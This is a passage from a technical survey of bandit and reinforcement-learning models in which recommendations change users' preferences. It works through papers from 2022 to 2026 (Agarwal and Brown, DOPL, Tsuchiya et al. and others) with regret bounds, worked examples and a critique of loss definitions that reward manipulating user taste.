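| The changed preferences (arm 2 ahead by 0.1) | 100,000 | 0 |

The two fixed standards lead to opposite conclusions, and we can't use the duels to decide which is right because each outcome reflects only what the user preferred at that moment. The outcomes also don't show whether the change was good for the user. Someone who has come to love arm 2 and someone who has only come to like arm 1 less could produce the same results. To tell them apart, the learner would need other information, such as what people later say about the time they spent.

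## Models in which past recommendations move preferences, 2022 to 2026

The models in this section give rules for how a user reacts to the learner, which researchers need in order to prove anything about such a user. None of the models is a dueling bandit in the usual sense, because the learner is scored on revenue, clicks or the number of people who favor an option, not on how well the options match the user's current taste.

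### A menu and a memory

*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a platform that shows a user a menu of k out of n items in each round. The user picks one item, and the platform observes the choice and earns that item's reward, such as ad revenue. Each item's reward may change arbitrarily from round to round but doesn't depend on what the user likes.

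The user's taste depends on a memory vector v, which lists each item's share of the user's past choices. A preference model, unknown to the platform, turns v into a score f_i(v) between some minimum f₀ and 1 for each item i. The user picks each item on the menu with a probability proportional to its score.

With a menu of two items, this gives a preference matrix for every state of memory:

P_v(a,b) = f_a(v)/[f_a(v) + f_b(v)].

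This is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward is the logarithm of the score and depends on the user's history. For example, suppose film i's score is 0.2 + 0.8v_i, where v_i is the film's share of the user's past choices. A user who has picked the comedy in six of ten choices and the documentary in one has scores of 0.68 and 0.28, so the comedy wins 71% of duels between them. If the platform then stops showing the comedy and the user picks the documentary in seven of the next ten choices, the totals are six and eight out of twenty. The scores become 0.44 and 0.52, and the comedy wins 46% of duels.

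Memory records the items the user picks but not the others on the menu, so the model can't represent a mere exposure effect. The platform also can't duel an item against itself, because the items on a menu must differ.

### What the platform can compete with

No platform can make the user pick its most profitable item every time, because every menu offers an alternative. Agarwal and Brown therefore compare the platform with distributions over items, where x_i is the share of choices that go to item i. The platform influences these shares by setting the probability of showing each menu.

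Which shares are possible depends on the user's current memory. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, give a simple test. For menus of two, the platform can produce x at memory v exactly when every item i satisfies

x_i/f_i(v) ≤ Σ_{j≠i} x_j/f_j(v).

The ratio x_i/f_i(v) measures how much menu space item i needs, and an item can fill only one of the two places on each menu.

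The benchmark in the 2022 paper is the set of distributions that pass this test at every possible memory. The paper calls these distributions everywhere instantaneously realizable. The benchmark can be modest. For example, if a film's score can fall to 0.2 while all the others are at 1, the film gets at most a sixth of the choices in any such distribution.

Regret is linear against stronger benchmarks, even if the platform knows the preference model exactly. Agarwal and Brown prove this with two examples, both with two-item menus. In one, the user likes item 2 less the more often they have picked item 1. Item 1 gives a reward of 1/22 in the first half of the run, and item 2 gives a reward of 1 in the second half. A user with a balanced memory is equally likely to pick either item from a menu of both, and the benchmark assumes this even split in every round. Its average reward is about 0.261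 per round. A platform can average at most about 0.25, because promoting item 1 early makes the user less likely to pick item 2 later.

The other example evaluates the benchmark on the history its own choices would have produced, as policy regret does. Items a and b give rewards at first, so the platform initially does best by showing that pair. Later only c gives rewards, but the user likes c only after picking it often. Showing b and c from the start would have built up that taste, but the platform can't know early on whether c will ever give rewards. By the time it finds out, the user's memory changes too slowly for the platform to catch up.

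The 2022 algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, against the modest benchmark. It first learns the scores at memories close to an even spread over all items, then extrapolates those scores to every other memory, and then optimizes its menus. The extrapolation requires the score functions to belong to a known family, such as polynomials of limited degree.

Visiting all the different memories instead would take too long. If an item accounts for 500 of a user's first 1,000 choices, reducing its share to 40% takes at least 250 more choices, and each later change of the same size takes longer. The paper's lower bound implies that visiting 200 memories that differ from one another by 0.1 in both directions would take more than 170 million rounds, even if the platform could dictate every choice.

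The platform must also keep the user's choices diverse, as measured by their entropy. Apart from this requirement, changing the user's taste counts neither for nor against the platform.

### Shorter memories

The model in the 2024 paper gives older choices less weight. It multiplies the weight of each past choice by a factor γ every round, so the effective memory length is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 choices for γ = 0.99.

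If this length grows like T^c, with c at most 1, Agarwal and Brown obtain regret of order

(n/f₀)^(3/2) L^(1/4) T^(1 − c/4)

against the same benchmark, up to logarithms. Here L limits how quickly scores change with memory. The platform no longer needs a known family of functions. From time to time it stops optimizing and measures the scores again, using menus that all share one item, and this works because memory barely moves in the meantime. The bound is weak at realistic lengths. With ten items, f₀ = 0.2, L = 1 and a user who never forgets, it falls below T only after about 16 billion rounds.

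The platform can compete with a stronger benchmark if users prefer familiar items. Suppose each score stays within a factor σ of f₀ + (1 − f₀)v_i, so that an item becomes more attractive the more the user has picked it. The platform can then compete with any distribution over items that spreads a fraction φ of choices evenly. For pairs, φ = 8f₀σ². With ten items, f₀ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the benchmark includes a user who picks the most profitable item about 93% of the time.

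The platform gradually moves the user's whole memory toward the items that earn the most revenue. The regret is of order n⁴L(T^(1 − c/2) + T^(1/2 + c/2)), which is smallest when memory covers about √T choices, because a longer memory takes too long to move and a shorter one makes the measurements less reliable. The platform deliberately creates a habit, but the score counts only revenue, so it would be the same if the user later wished they had never formed it.

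When memory has a constant length, the platform can treat each item as one arm of an ordinary bandit. It keeps the chosen item on the menu for a long batch of rounds and fills the other places with the items the user remembers least. Regret is then of order T^(5/6) if users again like familiar items and the distribution of rewards rarely changes.

The problem can be very hard when familiarity and liking are not linked. Agarwal and Brown construct smooth preferences that depend only on recent choices, and show that regret can still grow linearly for on the order of n^(log n) rounds. The best items to show alongside the profitable one depend on the exact sequence of recent choices, and there are too many sequences to learn them all.

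A second hardness result shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the best distribution the platform could sustain, even when rewards are fixed and the preference model is fully known. The proof encodes a graph in the user's preferences. The profitable item becomes more attractive as the user's memory covers more vertices, but only if no two of those vertices share an edge. Finding the largest such set of vertices is a classic intractable problem.

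### Which of these results cover pairs

The definitions allow k = 2, but the theorems have further conditions.

| Result | Condition for menus of two | Covers pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) regret, unlimited memory (2022) | scores of at least 4/n | yes; with ten items, every duel must be between 29% and 71% |
| Linear regret against stronger benchmarks (2022) | none | yes |
| T^(1 − c/4) regret, long memory (2024) | scores of at least 2/n | yes; with ten items, between 17% and 83% |
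| Almost any distribution, long memory (2024) | σ at most √n/2 | yes, with four or more items |
| Almost any distribution, constant memory (2024) | φ is at least 48/n | only useful with well over 48 items |
| Linear regret, short memory (2024) | menus hold half of all items | no |
| Computational hardness (2024) | proof written for larger menus | apparently, after small changes |

Even when a theorem covers pairs, its regret depends on the platform's earnings, whereas dueling regret depends on the user's preferences between items. If every item earned the platform the same amount, the platform would incur no regret, no matter how much the user disliked the items it showed.

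Endogenous drift is compatible with low dynamic regret in duels when each choice affects preferences less than the one before. If this kind of user has unlimited memory, a single choice at round t moves each item's share by at most about 1/t. For the scores 0.2 + 0.8v_i, each entry of the preference matrix then changes by at most about 2/t, so the total variation V_T is at most about 2 ln T, or 28 over a million rounds. If the learner may also show two copies of an item, the DEX3.S bound for slow drift applies and gives a dynamic regret of about 65,000 for ten items over those rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a constant memory length, the bound can again become linear in T.

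### A hidden state that scales every reward

Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, consider a platform that shows one item at a time and observes only whether the user engages with it. Each arm i has two unknown numbers between 0 and 1. Its immediate appeal is r_i, and b_i is the state the user would end up in if they saw nothing else. The user's hidden state q_t starts at 1 and moves toward the b of whichever arm i_t the platform shows:

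q_{t+1} = (1 − λ)q_t + λb_{i_t}.

The user engages with arm i with probability q_t r_i. The state moves at rate λ. This form fits experiments by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), who showed groups of users different mixes of ads and tracked how their clicking changed.

Suppose λ = 1, so that the state depends only on the previous item. A clickbait article has r = 1 and b = 0, and a careful but dull one has r = 0 and b = 1. Showing either one forever earns nothing after the first round. Alternating them earns 1 in every second round, because each dull article restores the user's interest before the next clickbait article. If the platform starts with the clickbait, standard regret is zero whether it alternates or shows only clickbait, so standard regret doesn't distinguish the two policies.

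Khosravi and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best sequence of arms for the whole run, as in complete policy regret. They prove that every algorithm with low standard regret has linear regret against this benchmark in some cases.

Their main algorithm relies on the fact that showing one arm repeatedly brings the state close to that arm's b. For λ = 0.1 and an error of 0.01, this takes at most 66 rounds. The simplest version starts with a known arm whose b is close to 1. It restores the user with this arm and then shows arm i once, which gives a nearly clean sample of r_i. Showing arm i many times in a row gives samples of r_i·b_i instead. Dividing the two averages yields b_i, and the learner can then plan a good sequence. The regret is of order

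[K log T · log λ/log(1 − λ)]^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For ten arms and a million rounds, the formula gives about 145,000 when λ = 0.1. When λ = 0.001, restoring the user takes so long that the formula gives about 984,000, which is almost no guarantee.

Other algorithms handle extreme values of λ. If λ is far below 1/T, the state hardly changes during the run, and a version of EXP3 that ignores the state does well. If λ is within about 1/√T of 1, alternating between at most two arms is optimal or nearly optimal. The learner can then treat each pair of arms as a single arm, and its regret is of order K√T, up to logarithms. The case where λ is about 1/T remains open, and the EXP3 variant guarantees only about 63% of the best sequence's reward there.

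These algorithms need to know roughly how large λ is. When λ is completely unknown, Khosravi and colleagues still obtain a T^(2/3) rate, but only if λ lies outside a certain range of small values or the arms' long-run effects differ enough.

In this model, q is meant to represent the user's happiness with the platform, but lowering it matters only because it reduces later clicks. The state q multiplies every arm's reward by the same number, so it never changes which arm the user likes best. The model therefore describes a user who loses interest in the whole platform rather than one who comes to prefer documentaries to comedies. If a user chose between two arms in proportion to q·r_a and q·r_b, q would cancel and the duel would carry no information about the state.

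### Shifting a population on purpose

In *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024), the learner aims to change people's preferences. There are two arms and two types of user, and type 1 prefers arm 1. The goal is to make as much of the population as possible type 1. In each round, one user arrives, and the learner sees the user's type, shows one arm, and observes whether the user likes it. A type i user likes arm j with probability b_ij.

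An urn of colored balls represents the population, and the share of type 1 balls is the chance that the next user is type 1. If each type always picked its own arm in a duel, this share would be P_t(1,2). In the main version of the model, each round adds one ball. If the user likes the recommended arm, the new ball has that arm's type, and otherwise it has the other type. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the share less, so the population becomes harder to influence. In a second version, the number of balls stays the same and individual balls change color.

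Showing arm 1 to a type 1 user adds a type 1 ball with probability b₁₁. Showing them arm 2 adds one with probability 1 − b₁₂, because disliking arm 2 counts in favor of arm 1. The learner should therefore show a type 1 user arm 1 only if b₁₁ + b₁₂ is greater than 1. Likewise, it should show a type 2 user arm 2 only if b₂₁ + b₂₂ is less than 1.

The best policy can leave users liking little of what they see. In one of the paper's examples, type 1 users like arm 1 with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.1, while type 2 users like them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. The best policy here is to show everyone arm 2. In the long run, about 83% of the population then favors arm 1, and users like what they see only 17% of the time. If the learner instead gave each user their preferred arm, 62.5% would favor arm 1 and users would like 62.5% of what they saw.

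In each round, Nadkarni and colleagues compare the learner's expected gain in type 1 balls with that of the best policy, starting both from the population that the learner has produced. Cumulative regret is the sum of these differences. They argue that comparing two policies in a round makes sense only if both face the same population.

This definition leaves out the later effects of a mistake. In the example above, suppose a mistake leaves the urn one type 1 ball short when it holds ten balls. Fewer type 1 users then arrive, so fewer type 1 balls join the urn. Under the paper's formula for the expected share, the deficit grows to about 16 balls by the time the urn holds 10,000. One-step regret counts the deficit as one ball. However, the deficit shrinks as a share of the urn, from 10% to 0.16%.

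The definition also makes the learning problem much easier. For each type of user, the learner faces an ordinary two-armed bandit in which each arm has a fixed probability of producing the payoff, a new type 1 ball. Recommendations change the population, but this affects only how often each type arrives, which is why logarithmic regret is possible.

Nadkarni and colleagues prove a bound of order log T for Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws plausible values of the b_ij at random and acts as if they were true. They assume in their proof that each arm appears in a constant share of rounds, strictly between 0 and 1, which can't be right for a learner that eventually settles on the better arm. The result still holds because the algorithm amounts to running standard Thompson sampling separately for each type, which has well-known logarithmic bounds.

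### A generative model and its users

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a model that trains on its own outputs after users pick the ones they like. In round t, the model produces output x with probability p_t(x). The reward of an output is the inner product of its feature vector φ(x) and the user's taste vector w_t. Users see K outputs drawn at random and pick one. When K = 2, they choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, with a factor τ that determines how strongly rewards affect choices.

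For K = 2, let B_t(x) be the chance that x beats a random output of the current model. This is a weighted Borda score in which the model's own probabilities are the weights. The two updates are then

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η)p_ref(x) + 2ηp_t(x)B_t(x),

w_{t+1} = (1 − β)w_t + β·(average features of the new model's outputs).

Here η is the share of training data that users picked from the model's outputs, and the rest comes from a fixed reference collection p_ref. The rate β determines how quickly users come to like what they see.

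Suppose the model makes only comedies and documentaries, in equal numbers, and users slightly prefer comedies, with w = (0.6, 0.4). With τ = 5, comedies win 73% of mixed duels. If η = 1 and β = 0.01, comedies make up 62% of outputs after one round and more than 99% after eight. The users' taste has hardly moved by then, and even if it never moved, comedies would pass 99% after nine rounds. Selection therefore causes most of the collapse, and the users' taste shifts toward comedies later.

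Wei and colleagues prove that when η = 1, any one output is a possible end point, where the model produces only that output and users want only that output. They also prove that the system converges to such a point if it starts close enough to it. For K = 2, τ = 5 and two unrelated kinds of output, this theorem applies only if one kind already makes up about 99.996% of the total. It therefore doesn't cover the example above, although the collapse occurs there too.

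Reference data can prevent the collapse. If η is small enough, the system converges to a single end point from any start. But the theorem's condition on η is extremely strict. It requires η to be below about one in ten billion for τ = 5, and below one sixth even if users were almost indifferent between outputs.

The experiments suggest that much less reference data is enough. Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds with simulated users, again with τ = 5. The users in effect chose from unlimited candidates instead of pairs. Without reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95% when users initially wanted airplanes, and cats took over when users initially wanted cats. With 90% reference data, all ten kinds of image kept roughly equal shares in both cases. Wei and colleagues ran most settings only once. The simulated users' taste also followed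 the assumed update rule, so the experiments don't test whether real people react this way.

Wei and colleagues also choose the lowest-cost reference data that keeps certain kinds of output above a minimum share. This protects output variety, but the method neither rewards nor penalizes changes in users' taste.

The convergence theorems give conditions under which each outcome is stable, but they don't bound regret. Regret compares a learner's choices with better ones, and this model has no learner choosing which outputs to compare. The theorems also don't measure what users lose before convergence.

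## Pairwise feedback when the pair shown changes the user's state, 2024 to 2026

In the last section's models, recommendations can change the user, but the learner is scored on revenue, clicks or converts. Two recent papers are closer to a dueling bandit because the learner sees only which option wins each comparison, and its goal depends on the preferences behind those outcomes. Both build on the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions with lasting effects.

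In each step of a Markov decision process, the learner observes the current state and picks an action. The action brings a reward or a loss, and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The learner follows a policy, which sets the probability of each action in each state. In a film app, the states might be "keen" and "bored", and showing two similar films might make a keen user bored with probability 0.3. A good policy accounts for both a pair's immediate reward or loss and its effect on the user's state. An ordinary dueling bandit with fixed preferences has only one state.

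### Options with states of their own

Xiong, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *DOPL*, start from restless bandits, a model that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. Each of N arms has its own state. In every step the learner activates B of the arms, and an arm's state changes by one set of probabilities if the arm is active and by another if it isn't. Arm n in state s has a hidden reward r_n(s) between 0 and 1. The learner wants the highest long-run average reward but observes only comparisons between active arms. These follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a separate score for each combination of arm and state:

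P(arm m in state s beats arm n in state u) = σ(r_m(s) − r_n(u)).

With B = 2, this is a dueling bandit whose options change when the learner shows them, except that the learner must show two different arms. Suppose a comedy has a reward of 0.9 when fresh and 0.3 when stale because the user has seen too much of it, while a documentary always has a reward of 0.5. The comedy then wins 60% of their duels when fresh and 45% when stale. If showing the comedy makes it stale and resting it makes it fresh again, the learner's choices determine which film is more likely to win.

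In the main applications that Xiong and colleagues have in mind, the arms are people, such as users of a phone app, patients with sleep apnea or mothers in a health program. The learner decides whom to contact and then observes which of two contacted people is more engaged. These comparisons measure how two people behave rather than one person's preferences, but the mathematics is the same.

### How DOPL learns

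The DOPL (direct online preference learning) algorithm divides the run into episodes of H steps and updates its policy after each one. The arms' states carry over from one episode to the next. DOPL has to learn how the states change and how much each arm is worth in each state.

To estimate how arms move between states, DOPL counts how often each arm went from one state to another, with and without activation, and puts a confidence interval around each estimated probability. With ten arms and four states per arm, an estimate based on 1,000 observations is accurate to within 0.12 after 100,000 steps, at the confidence level used in the experiments. An estimate based on 10,000 observations is accurate to within 0.04.

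DOPL estimates rewards relative to a reference, which is one arm in one state. If another arm in some state beats the reference with probability F, the Bradley-Terry model implies that its reward is higher by ln[F/(1 − F)]. DOPL doesn't need the reference's own reward, because that reward adds the same constant to the value of every policy.

Direct comparisons with the reference may be rare, since both arms must be active while the reference arm is in the right state. DOPL therefore also infers results through a third arm. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats the reference 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so X should beat the reference 69% of the time. The error of the inferred value is at most 1.3 times the sum of the errors of the two estimates used to compute it. DOPL uses the direct or the inferred value, whichever has the smaller error bound. Inferring results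 also reduces the number of duels needed. With four active arms, three duels per step are enough, while comparing all pairs would take six.

The shortcut depends entirely on the Bradley-Terry model. In the opening film table, the comedy beats the thriller 55% of the time and the thriller beats the documentary 90% of the time. The shortcut would therefore give the comedy a 92% chance of beating the documentary, but the true figure is 70%. The model can't represent that table anyway, because rewards between 0 and 1 limit every winning probability to 73%.

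DOPL then plans as if its uncertain estimates were favorable. It adds the error bound to each estimated preference and picks the most promising movement probabilities within the confidence intervals, so it keeps trying arms with little data. Finding the best B arms for every combination of states is intractable, since ten arms with four states each have about a million combinations. DOPL solves an easier problem in which B arms need to be active only on average. A linear program gives the share of its time in each state that an arm should spend active. This share is the arm's index in that state, and in each step DOPL activates the B arms with the highest indices.

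The linear program, as printed, includes the rewards of inactive arms, despite the paper's assumption that these are zero. Including them makes sense for patients, who benefit from good habits even in weeks when they aren't called. For film recommendations, the program should count only the rewards of the films shown.

### A square-root bound and its gaps

Xiong and colleagues state that, with high probability, DOPL's regret is of order

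(c + B/(1 − D)) √(NST log T),

where S is the number of states per arm, c depends on how one-sided the preferences are, and D, between 0 and 1, measures how long the arms' starting states continue to matter. The benchmark is an index policy of the same kind that knows all the rewards and movement probabilities. Its arms pass through the states that its own actions produce, so this is a form of policy regret. It isn't necessarily the best possible policy, though. Index policies of this kind approach the optimum when there are many arms and many active places, and only under a further assumption. A duel has just two places.

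The printed proof doesn't fully establish the rate. One step produces a term of order B/(1 − D) for every episode, but the final bound omits it. With episodes of fixed length, that term grows linearly in T, so the √T rate requires episodes that get longer as the run does. Another step counts all the time an arm spends in a state as time when it was compared with the reference, but inactive arms aren't compared. The supporting lemmas also contain a factor of N where the theorem has √N.

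The factor 1/(1 − D) can be very large when there are many arms, because two very different combinations of states rarely lead to the same combination one step later. For the first experiment below, the formula gives a value greater than the largest possible total reward.

That experiment simulates an app with ten users, four levels of engagement and four messages per step, over 400,000 steps. A message lifts a lapsed user by two levels with probability 0.7. The other two simulate a clinic that can support eight of 20 sleep apnea patients at a time and a health program that can call ten of 20 mothers. In all three, DOPL earned nearly as much as the policy with full knowledge and did better than random choice and three methods that first estimate a numerical reward for each arm. Only DOPL's regret grew more slowly than T. The simulations generated the comparisons from the Bradley-Terry model,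 so the results support the algorithm but don't show that real comparisons fit the model.

In DOPL's model, an arm's state can change even when the learner doesn't select it, but the reward for each state and the transition probabilities stay constant over time.

### A user with a state, and preferences that also change from outside

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, model the user as having a state. There are T episodes of H steps, each of which might represent one evening on a film app, and every episode begins in the same state. In each step, the learner observes the state, shows a pair of arms (possibly the same arm twice) and sees which one wins. The user then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the pair.

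Each state has its own preference matrix, which may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. An oblivious adversary chooses the matrices for all episodes before the first one begins. The model therefore includes both kinds of drift. For example, the season can change what a bored user prefers, and the learner's choices determine whether the user is bored.

The loss in a step is one minus the average Borda score of the two arms shown, where each score includes a comparison of the arm with itself, won with probability one half. Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the fixed policy that has the lowest total loss over all episodes. The benchmark's loss is computed on the states that policy would have produced, so this too is policy regret. The benchmark policy can respond to the user's state, but it stays the same across episodes and so cannot adapt to changes between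 them, such as a change of season.

### Planning with visit probabilities

A policy affects losses in a complicated way, because each pair changes which states come later. Tsuchiya and colleagues simplify this with occupancy measures, an established tool for decision processes. An occupancy measure is a table q whose entry q(s,a) is the probability that an episode includes a visit to state s in which the learner shows pair a. The expected loss of episode t is then a simple sum,

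Σ_{s,a} q(s,a) ℓ_t(s,a),

where ℓ_t(s,a) is the loss of that pair in that state. A table is valid if, in every state, the probability of arriving equals the total probability of showing some pair there. The learner can therefore choose directly among valid tables and read the policy off the one it picks. The algorithm takes the table with the lowest estimated loss so far, minus a bonus for spreading probability widely, which follows the same principle as the exponential weights in EXP3.

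To estimate the losses, the learner needs comparisons that it would not otherwise make. In every state it visits, with probability ρ, it shows a pair drawn uniformly from all K² ordered pairs. Otherwise, it follows the rest of its policy. The estimates use only the uniform comparisons. Each one gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of every arm's Borda score in the state where it was made.

Rarely visited states pose a problem. If the user reaches a state in 1% of episodes and ρ is 0.1, the learner makes a uniform comparison there about once in 1,000 episodes and has to multiply the result by 1,000. But such a state also contributes little to the expected loss, and the two effects cancel in the proof. The algorithm must include the forced comparisons in the policy it optimizes, because adding them afterwards would change how often the user reaches each state and make the visit probabilities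 in the table wrong.

Dueling-EXP3, the Borda algorithm for ordinary duels, draws its two arms independently. Tsuchiya and colleagues use a small example to show why this fails when the pair shown changes the user's state. Suppose a policy pairs arm 1 with itself half the time and arm 2 with itself the other half. Each arm fills half the places, but the two never appear together. Independent draws with the same frequencies would show a mixed pair half the time. The average loss would be the same in an ordinary Borda bandit, but if mixed pairs annoy the user, the independent draws lead to different states and a different loss for the rest of the episode. Their algorithm therefore keeps a probability for every ordered pair.

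### The price of a changing state

Up to constants, the proof bounds the regret by

(H log(SK²))/η + ηSKT/ρ + ρH²T,

where S is now the number of states of the user and η is the learning rate. The first two terms come from slow adaptation and from noise. The last is the cost of the forced comparisons. There are about ρHT of them over the run, and each can spoil the rest of its episode at a cost of up to H. With the best choice of η and ρ, the regret is of order

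(H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

up to a logarithmic factor. For H = 8 steps, S = 20 states, K = 10 arms and a million episodes, this is about 468,000, out of a possible 8 million.

If the pair shown did not affect the next state, a bad comparison would add regret only at its own step. Each state would be a separate dueling bandit, and Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that the best possible regret rate would be (H²SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3), or about 234,000 in the same example. A user who reacts to the pairs therefore raises the worst-case regret by a factor of H^(1/3), which is 2 for episodes of eight steps and 10 for episodes of 1,000.

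No algorithm can avoid this factor. The lower bound extends the earlier construction with good and bad arms, in which only duels that include a bad arm help to identify the good arm that is slightly better than the rest. Here, any pair with a bad arm also sends the user to a penalty state until the episode ends. The user is indifferent between all arms in that state, so every pair has a loss of 0.5, at least 0.2 more than the best pair would have had. Finding an advantage of size ε among K arms still takes about K/ε² informative duels, but each now adds regret on the order of H. The learner has to repeat this search in about S different states, and the total regret matches the upper bound except for the logarithm. Tsuchiya and his co-authors used AI models to improve both bounds for the October 2026 revision of the paper.

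These figures apply when the learner knows how each pair changes the user's state. Otherwise, the bound gains two terms, of order HSK√T and HS⁴K². Both grow more slowly with T than the original bound, but in the example the second alone exceeds the maximum regret until T reaches 16 million episodes.

The algorithm must also solve one optimization problem over all states in every episode. A faster variant keeps separate weights for each state and updates them with a simple formula, using estimates of the loss from the current step to the end of the episode. It adds a bonus for pairs that lead to rarely visited states. The variant's main regret term is larger by a factor of H^(1/3) K^(2/3), or about 9 in the example.

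Tsuchiya and colleagues tested both methods on small versions of the lower-bound construction. With three steps, six states and six arms, the main algorithm's regret grew like T^0.65 between 300,000 and 3 million episodes, close to the predicted T^(2/3). The faster variant's exponent fell from 0.85 to 0.72 as runs got longer, and it took between a fifth and a seventeenth of the main algorithm's computing time. The preference matrices stayed fixed within each run, so the experiments test how a changing state affects regret, but not how well the methods handle preferences that change for outside reasons.

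### What a state can record

Both models require a finite set of states that the learner can observe, and a state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. For the earlier user who comes to prefer a documentary after 21 showings, a counter from 0 to 21 is enough. If ten films each need such a counter, the user has about 27 trillion possible states, and the bound by Tsuchiya and colleagues is useless. DOPL needs only 220 combinations of film and state, because each film's counter moves separately. This rules out spillovers, such as one comedy making the user tired of another.

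Restarts are another limitation. An oblivious adversary chooses the preferences for each episode, so what the learner shows in one episode cannot affect what the user wants in the next. Representing a taste that develops over months would require treating those months as a single episode and each new episode as a new user. That is reasonable if users respond to recommendations in similar ways, but it makes H large. DOPL has no restarts and can represent lasting changes in a single run.

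In both models, the next state depends on what the learner shows, not on what wins. This fits boredom or mere exposure, because neither requires the user to choose. It doesn't fit a user who comes to like a film more because they chose it. The next state would then depend on the winner, and each item's chance of winning changes between episodes as preferences change. The probabilities of moving between states would therefore change too, but the proofs by Tsuchiya and colleagues require them to stay fixed.

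A platform also has to work from clicks because it can't observe a user's boredom. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, allow for a hidden internal state, such as a reader's mood or growing confidence in a text. This state may depend on everything in the episode so far. In their version of a duel, the learner runs two policies and a person compares the resulting sequences, either only at the end or also along the way.

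A learner provably can't treat a win for the left side as its reward, because it would then pair a good policy with a terrible one. One method instead keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the data, and duels the two whose difference is most uncertain. Its regret grows like √T times a measure of how complicated the hidden states can be.

That multiplier can be very large. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock, where only one sequence of choices earns a reward. With ten options at each of eight steps and feedback only at the end, any learner needs on the order of 100 million episodes. If feedback arrives after each step, the learner can find the right option for one step at a time.

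The parallel sequences suit a person who compares two finished answers from a language model, but not a single user of a recommender, who can't follow two separate sequences of films over the same month.

### When it pays to change the user

Tsuchiya and colleagues use a loss that can reward a learner for changing the user's preferences. The following calculation applies their definition to a case they do not discuss.

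Take two films. If the user is indifferent between them, both have a Borda score of 0.5. If the comedy always wins, its score is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and the documentary's is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. The loss of each pair is one minus the average score:

| Pair shown | User is indifferent | Comedy always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy twice | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Comedy and documentary | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Documentary twice | 0.50 | 0.75 |

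The lowest possible loss is 0.50 in the state where the user is indifferent and 0.25 in the state where one film always wins. With ten films, the first stays at 0.50 and the second falls to 0.05. The learner therefore lowers its loss by leading the user to a state with one-sided preferences.

Suppose a session has eight steps and the user initially likes a comedy and a documentary equally. Showing the comedy in both places in the pair changes nothing, but showing the documentary in both places puts the user off documentaries for the rest of the session. A policy that never changes the user's preferences has a total loss of 8 × 0.50 = 4. A policy that puts the user off documentaries in the first step and then shows only the comedy has a loss of 0.50 + 7 × 0.25 = 2.25. Over a million sessions, the first policy has a regret of 1.75 million. The upper bound on regret for this problem, which needs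 16 states, is about 254,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner with regret that low must put the user off documentaries in at least 85% of sessions.

Policy regret doesn't prevent this, because the best policy under this loss exploits the user's reaction. Measuring each pair against the best score available in the same state would instead make the lowest possible loss zero in every state. An enthusiastic user would then be no better for the learner than a bored one, and the learner could again lower its loss by making the user indifferent.

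DOPL avoids the problem by measuring rewards on one scale for all states. Suppose both films have a reward of 0.9, and overexposure lowers the documentary's to 0.3. The comedy then wins 65% of duels instead of 50%, so the lowest possible Borda loss falls from 0.50 to 0.43 and the change looks like an improvement. On DOPL's scale, the total reward for showing both films falls from 1.8 to 1.2, which gives the learner an incentive to stop showing the documentary for a while.

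That common scale requires each film's state to change separately. The comedy's reward has stayed the same, so its higher share of wins means the documentary's reward has fallen. A bad mood that lowered both rewards equally would cancel out in their duels, as would the hidden state in Khosravi and colleagues' model.

Another solution is to compare outcomes across states directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) define preferences between any two combinations of state and action. They look for a policy that does at least as well on average as any other, with each policy judged in the states it produces in the long run. This approach extends the von Neumann winner from arms to policies and needs no restarts. If people prefer two good films to one good film and one they dislike, it counts spoiling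 the documentary as a loss.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that such a policy exists and depends only on the current state, not the whole history. Computing it exactly takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions, and a simpler iterative method comes within order 1/√n of it after n iterations. These results are for planning with known preferences and don't bound the regret of learning from noisy duels. Ordinary duels can't supply the comparisons between states, because a user who chooses between two films is in the same state for both.
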